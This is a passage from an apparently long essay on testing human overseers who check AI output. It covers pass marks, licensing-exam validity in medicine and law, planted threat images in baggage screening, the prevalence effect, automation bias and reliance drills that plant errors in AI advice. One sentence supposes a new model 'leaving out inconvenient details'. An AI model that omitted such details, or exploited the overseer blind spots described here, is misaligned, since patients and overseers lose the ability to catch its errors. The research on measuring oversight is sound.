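| Wrong plan or follow-up | 15 | A repeat scan in six months instead of six weeks |
| Wrong person or side of the body | 10 | The mother's cancer appears as the patient's |
| No significant error | 100 | An unusually high dose that the doctor did intend |

The test includes the 100 sound notes to catch anyone who rejects every draft. A panel could use the Angoff method to set both the minimum hit rate and the maximum false-alarm rate. For four planted errors, it might estimate that a barely competent overseer would notice them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, which average to a minimum hit rate of 80%. For four sound notes, it might estimate that the same overseer would mistakenly flag them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which average to a maximum false-alarm rate of 10%.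 A candidate would have to meet both standards. Testing specialists call this conjunctive scoring, as opposed to compensatory scoring, in which a strong result in one part makes up for a weak one in another. ETS lists the choice between them among the issues to settle before setting a cut score.

An Angoff panel would have little experience to base its estimates on, because few people have knowingly met a barely competent checker of AI notes, whereas medical teachers have met many barely competent students. The borderline-group method has the same problem, since a supervisor can watch a student examine a patient but can't see an overseer failing to notice something. And if barely competent clinicians do overlook half of all wrong doses, a panel that estimates this correctly will set a standard of 50%.

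Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, object to the method on similar grounds. They argue that judges should consider how important it is to get something right, not how difficult it is, and what every candidate should achieve, not what a weaker subgroup would. For overseers, this means starting from the harm a missed error does. The table below shows the total harm from false alarms and missed errors for each of the four overseers in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors. Each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and the totals are given under three assumptions about how bad a missed error is.

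| Overseer | Errors missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms | If it equals 40 | If it equals 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 1 | 310 | 320 | 350 | 410 |
| Flags moderately | 4 | 98 | 138 | 258 | 498 |
| Flags reluctantly | 10 | 17 | 117 | 417 | 1,017 |
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |

If a missed error is only as bad as ten false alarms, the hospital does best with the reluctant overseer. If it is as bad as more than about 14, the hospital should prefer the moderate one, and above about 71, the one who flags nearly a third of the sound notes. A false alarm on a draft note may take a few minutes of rereading, while a tenfold overdose can kill, so the ratio for dose errors is probably far above 71. For a slightly wrong follow-up date, it may be below 14. The hospital could reasonably require a hit rate of 95% for drug errors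 and a lower rate for other errors. With only 30 drug errors in the exam, though, luck would decide many results near 95%, as it does in raters' quizzes.

Choosing the ratio is a policy decision. Doctors and patients may disagree about how many needless checks are justified to prevent one injury, but they would at least understand the question. The panel also has to weigh the risk of certifying a candidate who is not good enough against the risk of rejecting one who is. Cizek recommends discussing the consequences of such mistakes while training the panel. A hospital could then use the Hofstee method as a check. If 60% of its clinicians failed, it would have to retrain them, improve the software or stop using it, and it would face strong pressure to lower the standard instead.

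The item bank would also go out of date much faster than a medical one. The signs of a heart attack change little in ten years, but developers replace models within months, and a new model may stop confusing similar drug names and start leaving out inconvenient details. An exam built from the old errors would still produce reliable scores, but it would test a skill that clinicians no longer needed. The examiners would have to collect errors from the current system continually and repeat the practice analysis whenever the system changed substantially.

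This causes trouble for equating, which assumes that an anchor item stays equally hard. Once a model stops confusing drug names, clinicians get out of practice at spotting that mistake, and fewer catch it in the exam. Examiners who rely on those anchors would underestimate both the new candidates' ability and the new exam's difficulty, and would set its pass mark too high. They can drop an anchor whose difficulty has shifted relative to the others. But if a new model eliminates most of the old errors at once, too few anchors will remain to link the two exams, and a panel will have to set the standard again. Until it does, the hospital can't assume that a clinician certified on the old model is fit to check the new one.

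## Medical boards and bar exams: whether scores predict good practice

An exam board can follow every step of standard setting and still pass the wrong people, because panels judge questions and rarely see the candidates at work. Researchers have to follow candidates into their jobs to find out whether scores predict good practice. Medicine has the best evidence of this kind because regulators record complaints and hospitals record deaths.

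In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The exam had 20 cases, in which trained people played the patients and physicians were the examiners. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors, and regulators had judged 696 of them valid. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the bottom quarter's rate was 52% higher.

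The difference is real but not huge. If the bottom quarter had drawn complaints at the same rate as everyone else, total complaints would have fallen by about 10%.

The clinical skills exam's other scores, for taking a history and solving problems, had no relationship with complaints. In the written exam, a section on clinical decisions predicted complaints better than the multiple-choice questions did. A score two standard deviations lower went with 51% more complaints for the decision section and 25% more for the multiple-choice section. The multiple-choice section was much more reliable (0.91 against 0.64), so choosing between the sections by reliability would have kept the worse predictor. The decision section tested only the steps in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that could affect the patient. Its stronger link with complaints supports weighting an exam for overseers towards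 the most harmful errors.

### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Complaints partly reflect a doctor's manners, so researchers have also studied patient deaths. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained abroad and taken Step 2 CK, the USMLE's clinical knowledge exam. After adjusting for severity of illness and features of the doctor and hospital, they found that patients' risk of death was 4% lower when the doctor's score was one standard deviation (about 20 points) higher.

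Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, found a similar result using scores from all three Steps. Their data covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and included American graduates. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

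The largest of these studies, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), compared exam scores with supervisors' opinions. It covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who treat hospital inpatients) and 455,120 hospital stays by older patients. Each doctor had a score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam and "milestone" ratings from the end of training. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days, but the difference in readmissions had disappeared by 30 days.

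The milestone ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than those with low ratings, a difference well within chance. Gray, who works for ABIM, takes this as support for standardised exams over evaluators' subjective judgements. The contrast between exams and ratings is less sharp than this suggests, because the margin of error for the ratings runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more. The ratings could have a small benefit that the study could not detect.

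Supervisors' ratings do predict how patients respond to a doctor. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) found that among 9,340 doctors, those rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports a similar link between ratings and patients' survey answers. Supervisors seem to notice how a doctor treats people, while exams seem to measure what the doctor knows. An employer who asked managers to rate AI overseers would probably learn who was diligent and pleasant to work with, but little about who misses errors.

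### Confounding and the missing failures

None of these studies proves that the knowledge measured by the exam saved lives, because a confounder, something that affects both the score and the outcome, could have created the link between them. For example, doctors with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals, where patients survive more often whoever treats them. This is a serious possibility, since Abulela and colleagues attributed 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death to hospitals and only 5% to doctors. Gray and colleagues addressed it by comparing doctors within the same hospital, but this doesn't remove differences inside a hospital, such as who works nights or takes the sickest patients.

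*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* points out that Norcini and colleagues never discuss causation directly but write as if they had shown it. ABIM's publicity goes further in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), where a co-author of the study calls the exam a measure of knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". A licensing board doesn't strictly need to know why a score predicts good care, but the prediction must depend on the doctor rather than the hospital, because refusing a licence to someone who happens to work in a bad hospital would not help its patients.

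Another difficulty makes a good exam look worse than it is. Researchers can follow only the people who passed, so nobody finds out how the weakest candidates would have done. Statisticians call this range restriction. If scores and later performance have a correlation of r among everyone who takes the exam, the correlation among those who pass is about

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of the passers' scores divided by the spread of everybody's. Suppose r is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve. If 90% of candidates pass, u is 0.84 and researchers would observe a correlation of 0.44. If only 40% pass, u is 0.56 and they would observe 0.31. An exam that fails many people will therefore seem to predict less, even if it is equally good.

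Abulela and colleagues make this point about their own result and think the true association is stronger. They are probably right, but correcting for range restriction assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line below the pass mark, where there are no data, and it might not. In the Canadian study, complaints rose as scores on the clinical decision section fell from 600 to 450, but Tamblyn and colleagues found no systematic effect outside that range. A board can also use range restriction to explain away any disappointing correlation.

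The Canadian study included 52 doctors who had never passed the clinical skills exam but practised anyway, because Canada was still phasing it in. The study therefore gave a little evidence about people whom such an exam normally excludes. An organisation introducing a test for AI overseers could collect similar evidence deliberately by testing everyone, setting no pass mark for the first six months, and having a second person recheck a sample of each overseer's approved outputs. The organisation would then know how low scorers perform before excluding any of them, and the rechecks would limit the harm from their mistakes.

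NBME staff carried out the analysis by Abulela and colleagues, using data that NBME controls and outsiders cannot get. The effect is similar to what others have found, but the result would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the exam could repeat the analysis. *A review on the impact of licensing examinations for doctors*, from the British medical regulator (GMC), found 23 papers with empirical evidence on the validity of these exams. The evidence was strongest on technical matters, which are the easiest for an exam board to study in-house.

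### The bar exam

Researchers have much less evidence about whether bar exam scores predict good legal practice. Nearly every American state requires law graduates to pass a bar exam, but courts do not publish a measure of each lawyer's results comparable to a doctor's patient death rate. Researchers have had to use disciplinary records or other lawyers' opinions, and they disagree about what these show.

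The dispute is partly about pass marks. Until recently, 41 jurisdictions shared the Uniform Bar Exam, which a national body scored uniformly, but their pass marks ranged from 260 to 270 out of 400, so a graduate who scored 265 passed in some and failed in others. California had its own exam and one of the highest pass marks, 1440 on a 2,000-point scale (often written as 144), when most states were between 1330 and 1360. After a record-low pass rate in 2016, David Faigman of UC Law San Francisco argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that California's standard kept out qualified graduates and did great financial and emotional harm, according to UC Law SF (2025).

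Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, replied with data on California lawyers. They could not get individual exam scores, so they estimated them from the average admissions-test results at each lawyer's law school and compared the estimates with public records of discipline. In their model, a lawyer who scored 1440 has about an 8.8% chance of being disciplined over a 35-year career, compared with 19% for a lawyer who scored 1330, the lowest pass mark under discussion.

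Since everyone from the same school gets the same estimated score, the model can't separate the effect of a low score from other things that go with attending a less selective school. Graduates of these schools may more often work alone for individual clients, who complain more than companies do. Anderson and Muller's other check is better because it uses when each lawyer was admitted. Most lawyers admitted in December passed at the first attempt, while more than half of those admitted in June had failed before. Anderson and Muller estimated from the two groups' discipline rates that about 3.8% of first-time passers and over 12% of repeaters faced discipline within 35 years. They say they have not shown that low scores are the cause, and they call on the licensing authorities to study the real scores.

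The main opposing evidence compares states. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) used discipline figures from up to 48 jurisdictions between 2013 and 2018 and found no relationship between a state's pass mark and its complaints, charges or disciplinary actions. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* reports the same finding from the same kind of data for the same years, so it adds little independent support.

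This null result is weak evidence that pass marks don't matter. Anderson and Muller found almost no public discipline in a lawyer's first ten years, so most of the lawyers disciplined in 2013–18 must have taken the exam long before, perhaps under a different pass mark. States also discipline lawyers at very different rates. In 2019, Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about one lawyer in 100, and Alaska and Rhode Island about one in 1,000. Such differences could easily hide any effect of the pass mark.

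*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) has a better design than the studies on either side of the debate. In the 1980s, four states abolished the diploma privilege, which had let graduates of some law schools practise without taking the bar exam. Rozema compared the disciplinary records of lawyers who entered before and after the change. The two groups had similar rates of public sanctions for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences then appeared and grew, but they were still modest after 20 years. So the exam may protect the public a little, many years into lawyers' careers, but far less than its defenders usually claim.

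Discipline is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish an excellent lawyer from a mediocre one who stays out of trouble. Faigman and his colleagues therefore studied ratings of lawyers' work in Nevada. Of 1,414 recently admitted lawyers, 524 took part and named supervisors, colleagues and a judge who could rate them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. A first-attempt exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings 2% higher from supervisors and 4% higher from judges, but with no change in colleagues' ratings. The researchers concluded that the exam has little practical value as a predictor.

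The researchers may be too harsh. Their percentages are shares of a five-point scale, so 4% means 0.2 points, and almost all the lawyers rated themselves between 3 and 5 on average. When ratings span such a narrow range, a difference of 0.2 points is not obviously trivial. The researchers also report that exam scores explained up to 12% of the variation in some ratings, a correlation of about 0.35. Many employers would be happy with a selection test that did as well. The three kinds of raters also agreed only modestly with one another, and no exam can closely predict inconsistent ratings. Still, a state that shuts people out of a profession should have to produce stronger evidence than this.

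This burden is heavier because the exam excludes some groups more than others. In 2021, white law graduates' first-attempt pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than Black graduates', 15 points higher than Native American graduates' and 13 points higher than Hispanic graduates'. Unequal schooling, money and time to study could all produce such a gap, so it doesn't prove that the questions are biased. But whatever the cause, a pass mark set higher than the evidence supports harms some groups much more than others. *Examining the California Cut Score* ran a simulation with real candidates' scores and found that a lower pass mark would have significantly narrowed the gap between white and minority candidates. California lowered its pass mark to 1390 in 2020.

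An overseers' exam could have the same problem. A nurse who reads English slowly might catch every wrong dose on the ward and still run out of time in an exam full of long instructions. Examiners should compare pass rates between groups and, where they find a gap, check whether the people who failed also miss more errors at work.

Nevada has since decided to change its exam. In May 2025, its Supreme Court approved a new system that includes a period of supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). Supervised work sounds closer to the job than multiple-choice questions do. However, the new system gives more weight to supervisors' judgement, which in medicine predicted complaints but not deaths.

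### Three exams that went wrong

In 2004, the USMLE added a clinical skills exam, in which candidates examined actors playing patients. It cost about $1,300 plus travel to one of five cities, and roughly 95% of American graduates passed at the first attempt. The organisers suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic and in January 2021 announced that it would not return. Critics had long argued, fairly, that the exam was too expensive for the very few people it caught.

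A medical licence implies that a doctor can talk to patients, and written questions are a poor substitute for watching one do it. Tamblyn and colleagues found that communication scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with written exam scores, or 0.23 after correcting for the unreliability of both. Examiners drop the skills that are expensive to test, but the certificate still implies that its holder has them. For overseers, the expensive part would be testing realistic work at normal speed over a whole shift, and certifiers might be tempted to use a quiz about automation bias instead.

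In January 2024, the organisers of the USMLE invalidated the scores of more than 800 people with links to Nepal, after statistical analysis suggested they had seen questions in advance. The organisers offered them retakes. One of the doctors sued, alleging discrimination, and a federal judge declined to restore the scores while the case went on.

Any exam that reuses questions is vulnerable to leaks, but examiners need repeated questions to equate scores across versions. Statistical detection helps, but it means accusing people based on patterns such as unusually similar answers. If a check wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest candidates, screening 100,000 of them would lead to 100 false accusations. Leaks would be harder to prevent among overseers, who may share an office and discuss unusual test cases.

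To save money, the State Bar of California replaced the national multiple-choice questions on its February 2025 bar exam with questions it commissioned itself. It also let candidates take the exam remotely, and the software crashed or froze for many of them. In April, the State Bar disclosed that its testing consultant, ACS Ventures, had developed 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions with the help of AI. The firm was also responsible for assessing whether the exam's questions had worked.

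The State Bar answered that panels of experts had reviewed the questions beforehand and that the multiple-choice section met its reliability target. Neither point removes the conflict of interest. A firm that evaluates its own questions has a reason to find them satisfactory, and an exam can meet a reliability target even with errors in its answer key. The conflict matters more than the use of AI, since NBME has tried AI-generated drafts too. An AI company that wrote the exam for its customers' overseers and then reported on the exam's quality would have the same conflict of interest as ACS Ventures.

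California's Supreme Court approved a lower pass mark to make up for the disruption and ordered a return to the national questions in July. The lower mark compensates candidates on average, but it is too generous to someone whose computer worked and may not be enough for someone who lost an essay.

### How long a pass stays valid

Exam scores can predict a doctor's results for years. Tamblyn and colleagues found a link between scores and complaints during the first 2 to 12 years of practice. This shows only that doctors who did better than their peers at the start tended to do better than them later. Their ranking would have looked the same if they had all become worse together.

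Lawyers forget some of what the bar exam tests. In 2021, Foster had 16 successful practising lawyers take a simulated national multiple-choice bar exam. None of them passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The group was tiny and had no reason to try hard. Still, it's hard to believe that all 16 were incompetent, so the exam probably tests some knowledge that working lawyers can do without, and forgetting it may not hurt their clients.

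Medical boards often require doctors to recertify. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) now lets them answer questions every three months instead of taking one long exam each decade. ABIM reports on a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took part in 2022 and 2023. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Because these patients were treated in the two years before the doctors joined, the result supports the test as a measure of current skill, but it isn't evidence that answering the questions made anyone a better doctor.

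To find that out, researchers need to compare doctors who must recertify with doctors who needn't. They can do this with ABIM's diplomates, because certificates issued before 1990 never expire. In a 2014 *JAMA* study, Hayes and colleagues compared the two groups among 105 internists at four hospitals for military veterans and found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care. With so few doctors, they could have missed a small effect, but recertification evidently had no large effect on these measures.

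AI may make skills fade faster, as Gaube and colleagues warn. Among their evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible polyps on the screen. Afterwards the centres did some examinations with the AI and some without, depending on the date, so doctors did not choose which patients got it. The researchers counted how often the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after:

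| Period | AI in use? | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), although each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If an overseer's hit rate fell by the same proportion, someone certified at 80% would be at about 63% within three months.

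The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned any centres to go without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may simply have been more tired. The bottom row of the table shows that even with AI's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it before. Lost skill could explain this if the software made up for only part of the loss, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would explain the lower rates with and without AI just as well. A study that kept a few centres free of AI could show whether AI was the cause.

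Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities it requires. These agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. The overseer loses practice at the task and receives so many requests for approval that she stops reading them closely. When something unusual happens, she may no longer know the work well enough to recognise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

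Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and a wrong one can mislead them. Both answers are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them experimentally. Much of its evidence on agents comes from developers' accounts of their own experience, and it doesn't report overseers' hit rates before and after months of this work. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) has the same limitation. It classifies 17% of its workplace AI risk scenarios as cases in which workers stop questioning or checking the agent, but these scenarios are not observations.

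Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, retrain from time to time and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. These remedies are easy enough to try before the evidence is complete. To find out whether they are needed, an employer could also test overseers without AI before introducing an AI system and again a few months later. If each test contains 30 errors, a fall from 80% to 65% in one person's hit rate could easily be luck, so the employer should look first at the team's average, where the same fall across 20 people would be hard to explain by chance.

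A repeated exam will detect lost skill better than lost attention. An overseer who has stopped reading the outputs she approves may still read every word during the exam and pass. To catch her, an employer would have to test her during ordinary work without her knowledge.

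## Planted errors in baggage screening, breast screening and AI-assisted work

Airports have tested people this way for more than 20 years. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of the X-rays without warning her. If she presses the button for a suspicious bag, a message tells her the weapon was artificial. If she lets the bag through, a message tells her she missed it. The industry calls this threat image projection, or TIP.

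One version of TIP inserts a stored X-ray of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, she has to check the image again without the inserted weapon, in case the bag also contains a real one. The other version shows a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon inside. Complete images can look more realistic, but they only work where the screener can't see the bags going into the machine.

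The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the rules for TIP in the EU. Each screener logs in under her own identifier, and the system keeps her results for at least 12 months. It must also notify her when she flags a bag with no artificial weapon in it. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

Under the regulation as first adopted (European Commission, 2015), X-ray screeners had to pass a standardised image test before they started work and recertify at least every three years. Recertification repeated the image test and added an evaluation of their performance on the job, for which threat image projection (TIP) scores are an obvious source. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, a screener whose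 TIP hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before returning to screening. The licensing exams for doctors and lawyers include no such check on daily work.

### What a TIP score is worth

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted weapons that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to put one in 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 every six months. To measure reliability, the researchers split each screener's plants into two random halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across all the screeners. Reliability rose with the number of plants, just as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for longer quizzes. Each screener needed to see this many plants:

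| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had not seen enough planted images to reach 0.8. The number needed had doubled, probably because the average hit rate had climbed above 90%, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. The data can't show whether the hit rate rose because screeners got better at their job or because they learned to recognise the stock images.

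A similar calculation applies to employers of AI overseers. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day, three of them with planted errors, would need about 71 working days to see 214 planted errors. After her first week, her employer would have her results on 15 planted errors.

Buser and colleagues also tested whether TIP scores predict how screeners do in the airport's regular covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests at the X-ray machines. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Few exam boards can check their scores against anything so close to the real task. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

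A TIP score still overstates the share of real weapons a screener would catch. Hit rates were higher for planted weapons than in the covert tests, so a screener who spots 90% of planted weapons will probably spot fewer than 90% of real ones.

The more serious gap is that the airport had no usable false-alarm rate. Its system recorded only the total number of rejected bags that had no planted threat, and screeners reject many such bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. A screener who flags on thin evidence will therefore get a better TIP score, and find more items in covert tests, than an equally skilled colleague who flags reluctantly. Some of the link between the two measures could come from willingness to flag rather than skill. Airports that use complete stored images can fix this by including images of bags they know are harmless.

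The planted images are also imperfect. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one. These flaws may have only a small effect on scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images and found weapons more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. The researchers estimate that without such images, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. However, the software places weapons at random, whereas a real attacker chooses where to hide one.

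### The covert tests of 2015

American airport security did far worse when outsiders tested it. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, could not discuss the secret figures in his testimony to Congress, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), but he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports. His testers were auditors with no special training, and Zenko points out in *How Not to Red Team* that they weren't especially skilled at getting items through, so a practised smuggler might have done at least as well.

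Roth's auditors tested the whole checkpoint and found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. The person watching the bags cannot see a mock bomb hidden under a tester's clothes, for example. The psychology article *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the result as a miss rate of about 95% for baggage screeners, but the figure covers the whole checkpoint.

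A checkpoint could therefore employ screeners with excellent TIP scores and still let most weapons through. A hospital could have the same problem if its overseers flagged every wrong dose that an AI system suggested but nobody read the flags. To detect this, a tester would have to plant an error and follow it until somebody stopped it or it was about to reach a patient.

Who runs the test also matters. The European airport's own quality-control team set the rules for choosing and hiding the items, whereas Roth's office was independent of the agency it tested. This and the wider scope of the American tests may explain part of the difference between the two results. Independent testing doesn't guarantee improvement. When Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014, it found no progress since its 2009 report, although the government had spent more than $550 million in between.

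### Rare errors are easier to miss

A person's hit rate usually falls when errors become rare, but the calculations for overseers have so far assumed that it stays the same. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

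People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the usual pattern, in which hits and false alarms both decrease and people decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also look at fewer objects in each image.

This could make an overseer's good exam result misleading even if her sensitivity never changes. Suppose she has a d′ of 2.1 and takes an exam in which half the outputs are wrong. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), she catches 85% of the errors and flags 15% of the good outputs. Back at work, where errors are rare, she becomes more reluctant to flag outputs, and her c rises to 0.7. With the same d′, she now flags only 4% of the good outputs but catches just 64% of the errors.

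Experts show the effect too. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known outcomes into radiologists' ordinary work, a few at a time so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. Low prevalence is normal in this job, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

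TIP is partly meant to help screeners miss fewer weapons, by making weapons less rare and giving regular feedback. There is little evidence that this works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments by Wolfe's group, which tried remedies such as slowing people down or having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback raised the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. An employer who wants to catch more errors might do better to pay for a second reader. Planted errors are easier to justify as a way to measure people's performance.

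### Breast-screening exams

Prevalence is only one reason why people behave differently in an exam. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues compared how nine radiologists interpreted mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory. The radiologists performed better and varied less from one another in the clinic, which Gur's team called the laboratory effect. Possible reasons are that in the laboratory no patient was waiting for the result and the radiologists had to use an unfamiliar rating form. An exam can therefore underrate people as well as overrate them, and an examiner can't assume that the two distortions cancel out.

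Britain has long tested the people who read mammograms. In a scheme called PERFORMS, readers in the national breast-screening programme regularly judge sets of 60 difficult cases. The organisers know which women had cancer, so the answer key doesn't depend on a vote of experts. Readers learn their own results and how they compare with their colleagues, and the organisers can identify readers whose results are unusually poor.

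In a 2020 study, Yan Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant association between readers' PERFORMS scores and their records in actual screening. Researchers will struggle to establish how strong the association is for any one reader, because real cancers are so rare. At the North American rate, someone who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year sees only 15 to 20 cancers, too few for researchers to judge much about the quality of the exam from that reader's hit rate at work.

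In a 2023 study that used two PERFORMS sets, Chen's team found that 552 readers caught 90% of the cancers on average but also flagged about 24% of the breasts without cancer. In everyday screening, the British programme calls back about 4% of women. Some of the difference arises because the test cases are harder than usual. But the readers also know that a PERFORMS set contains many cancers, which very likely makes them readier to flag. PERFORMS is probably better for comparing readers than for predicting how many cancers each will catch in the clinic.

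### Wrong advice from a machine

These readers judged images without help, whereas an overseer sees the machine's answer first. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

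| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

An examiner who gave these radiologists only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced. That group had only five members, however, and still went wrong more than half the time. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. If the prevalence effect applies here too, radiologists may be worse at noticing a system's mistakes when they are rarer.

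Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy to diagnose six written cases. All could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw unaltered advice. The trial was small and the cases were on paper, but because the doctors were randomly assigned, the planted errors probably caused the difference.

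### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose bringing planted errors into ordinary work with AI. They call a person over-reliant when she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve better by herself. A reliance drill deliberately makes the AI's advice worse to see whether she follows it. Their procedure has five steps:

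1. Investigators decide what kind of mistake to plant. It must not be too obvious, and it must make the AI's answer worse than the person's own would be.
2. They assess the risk. An unannounced drill during real work is the most realistic, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they should run drills only in a separate training environment.
3. They run the drill and record whether the person rejects the bad advice.
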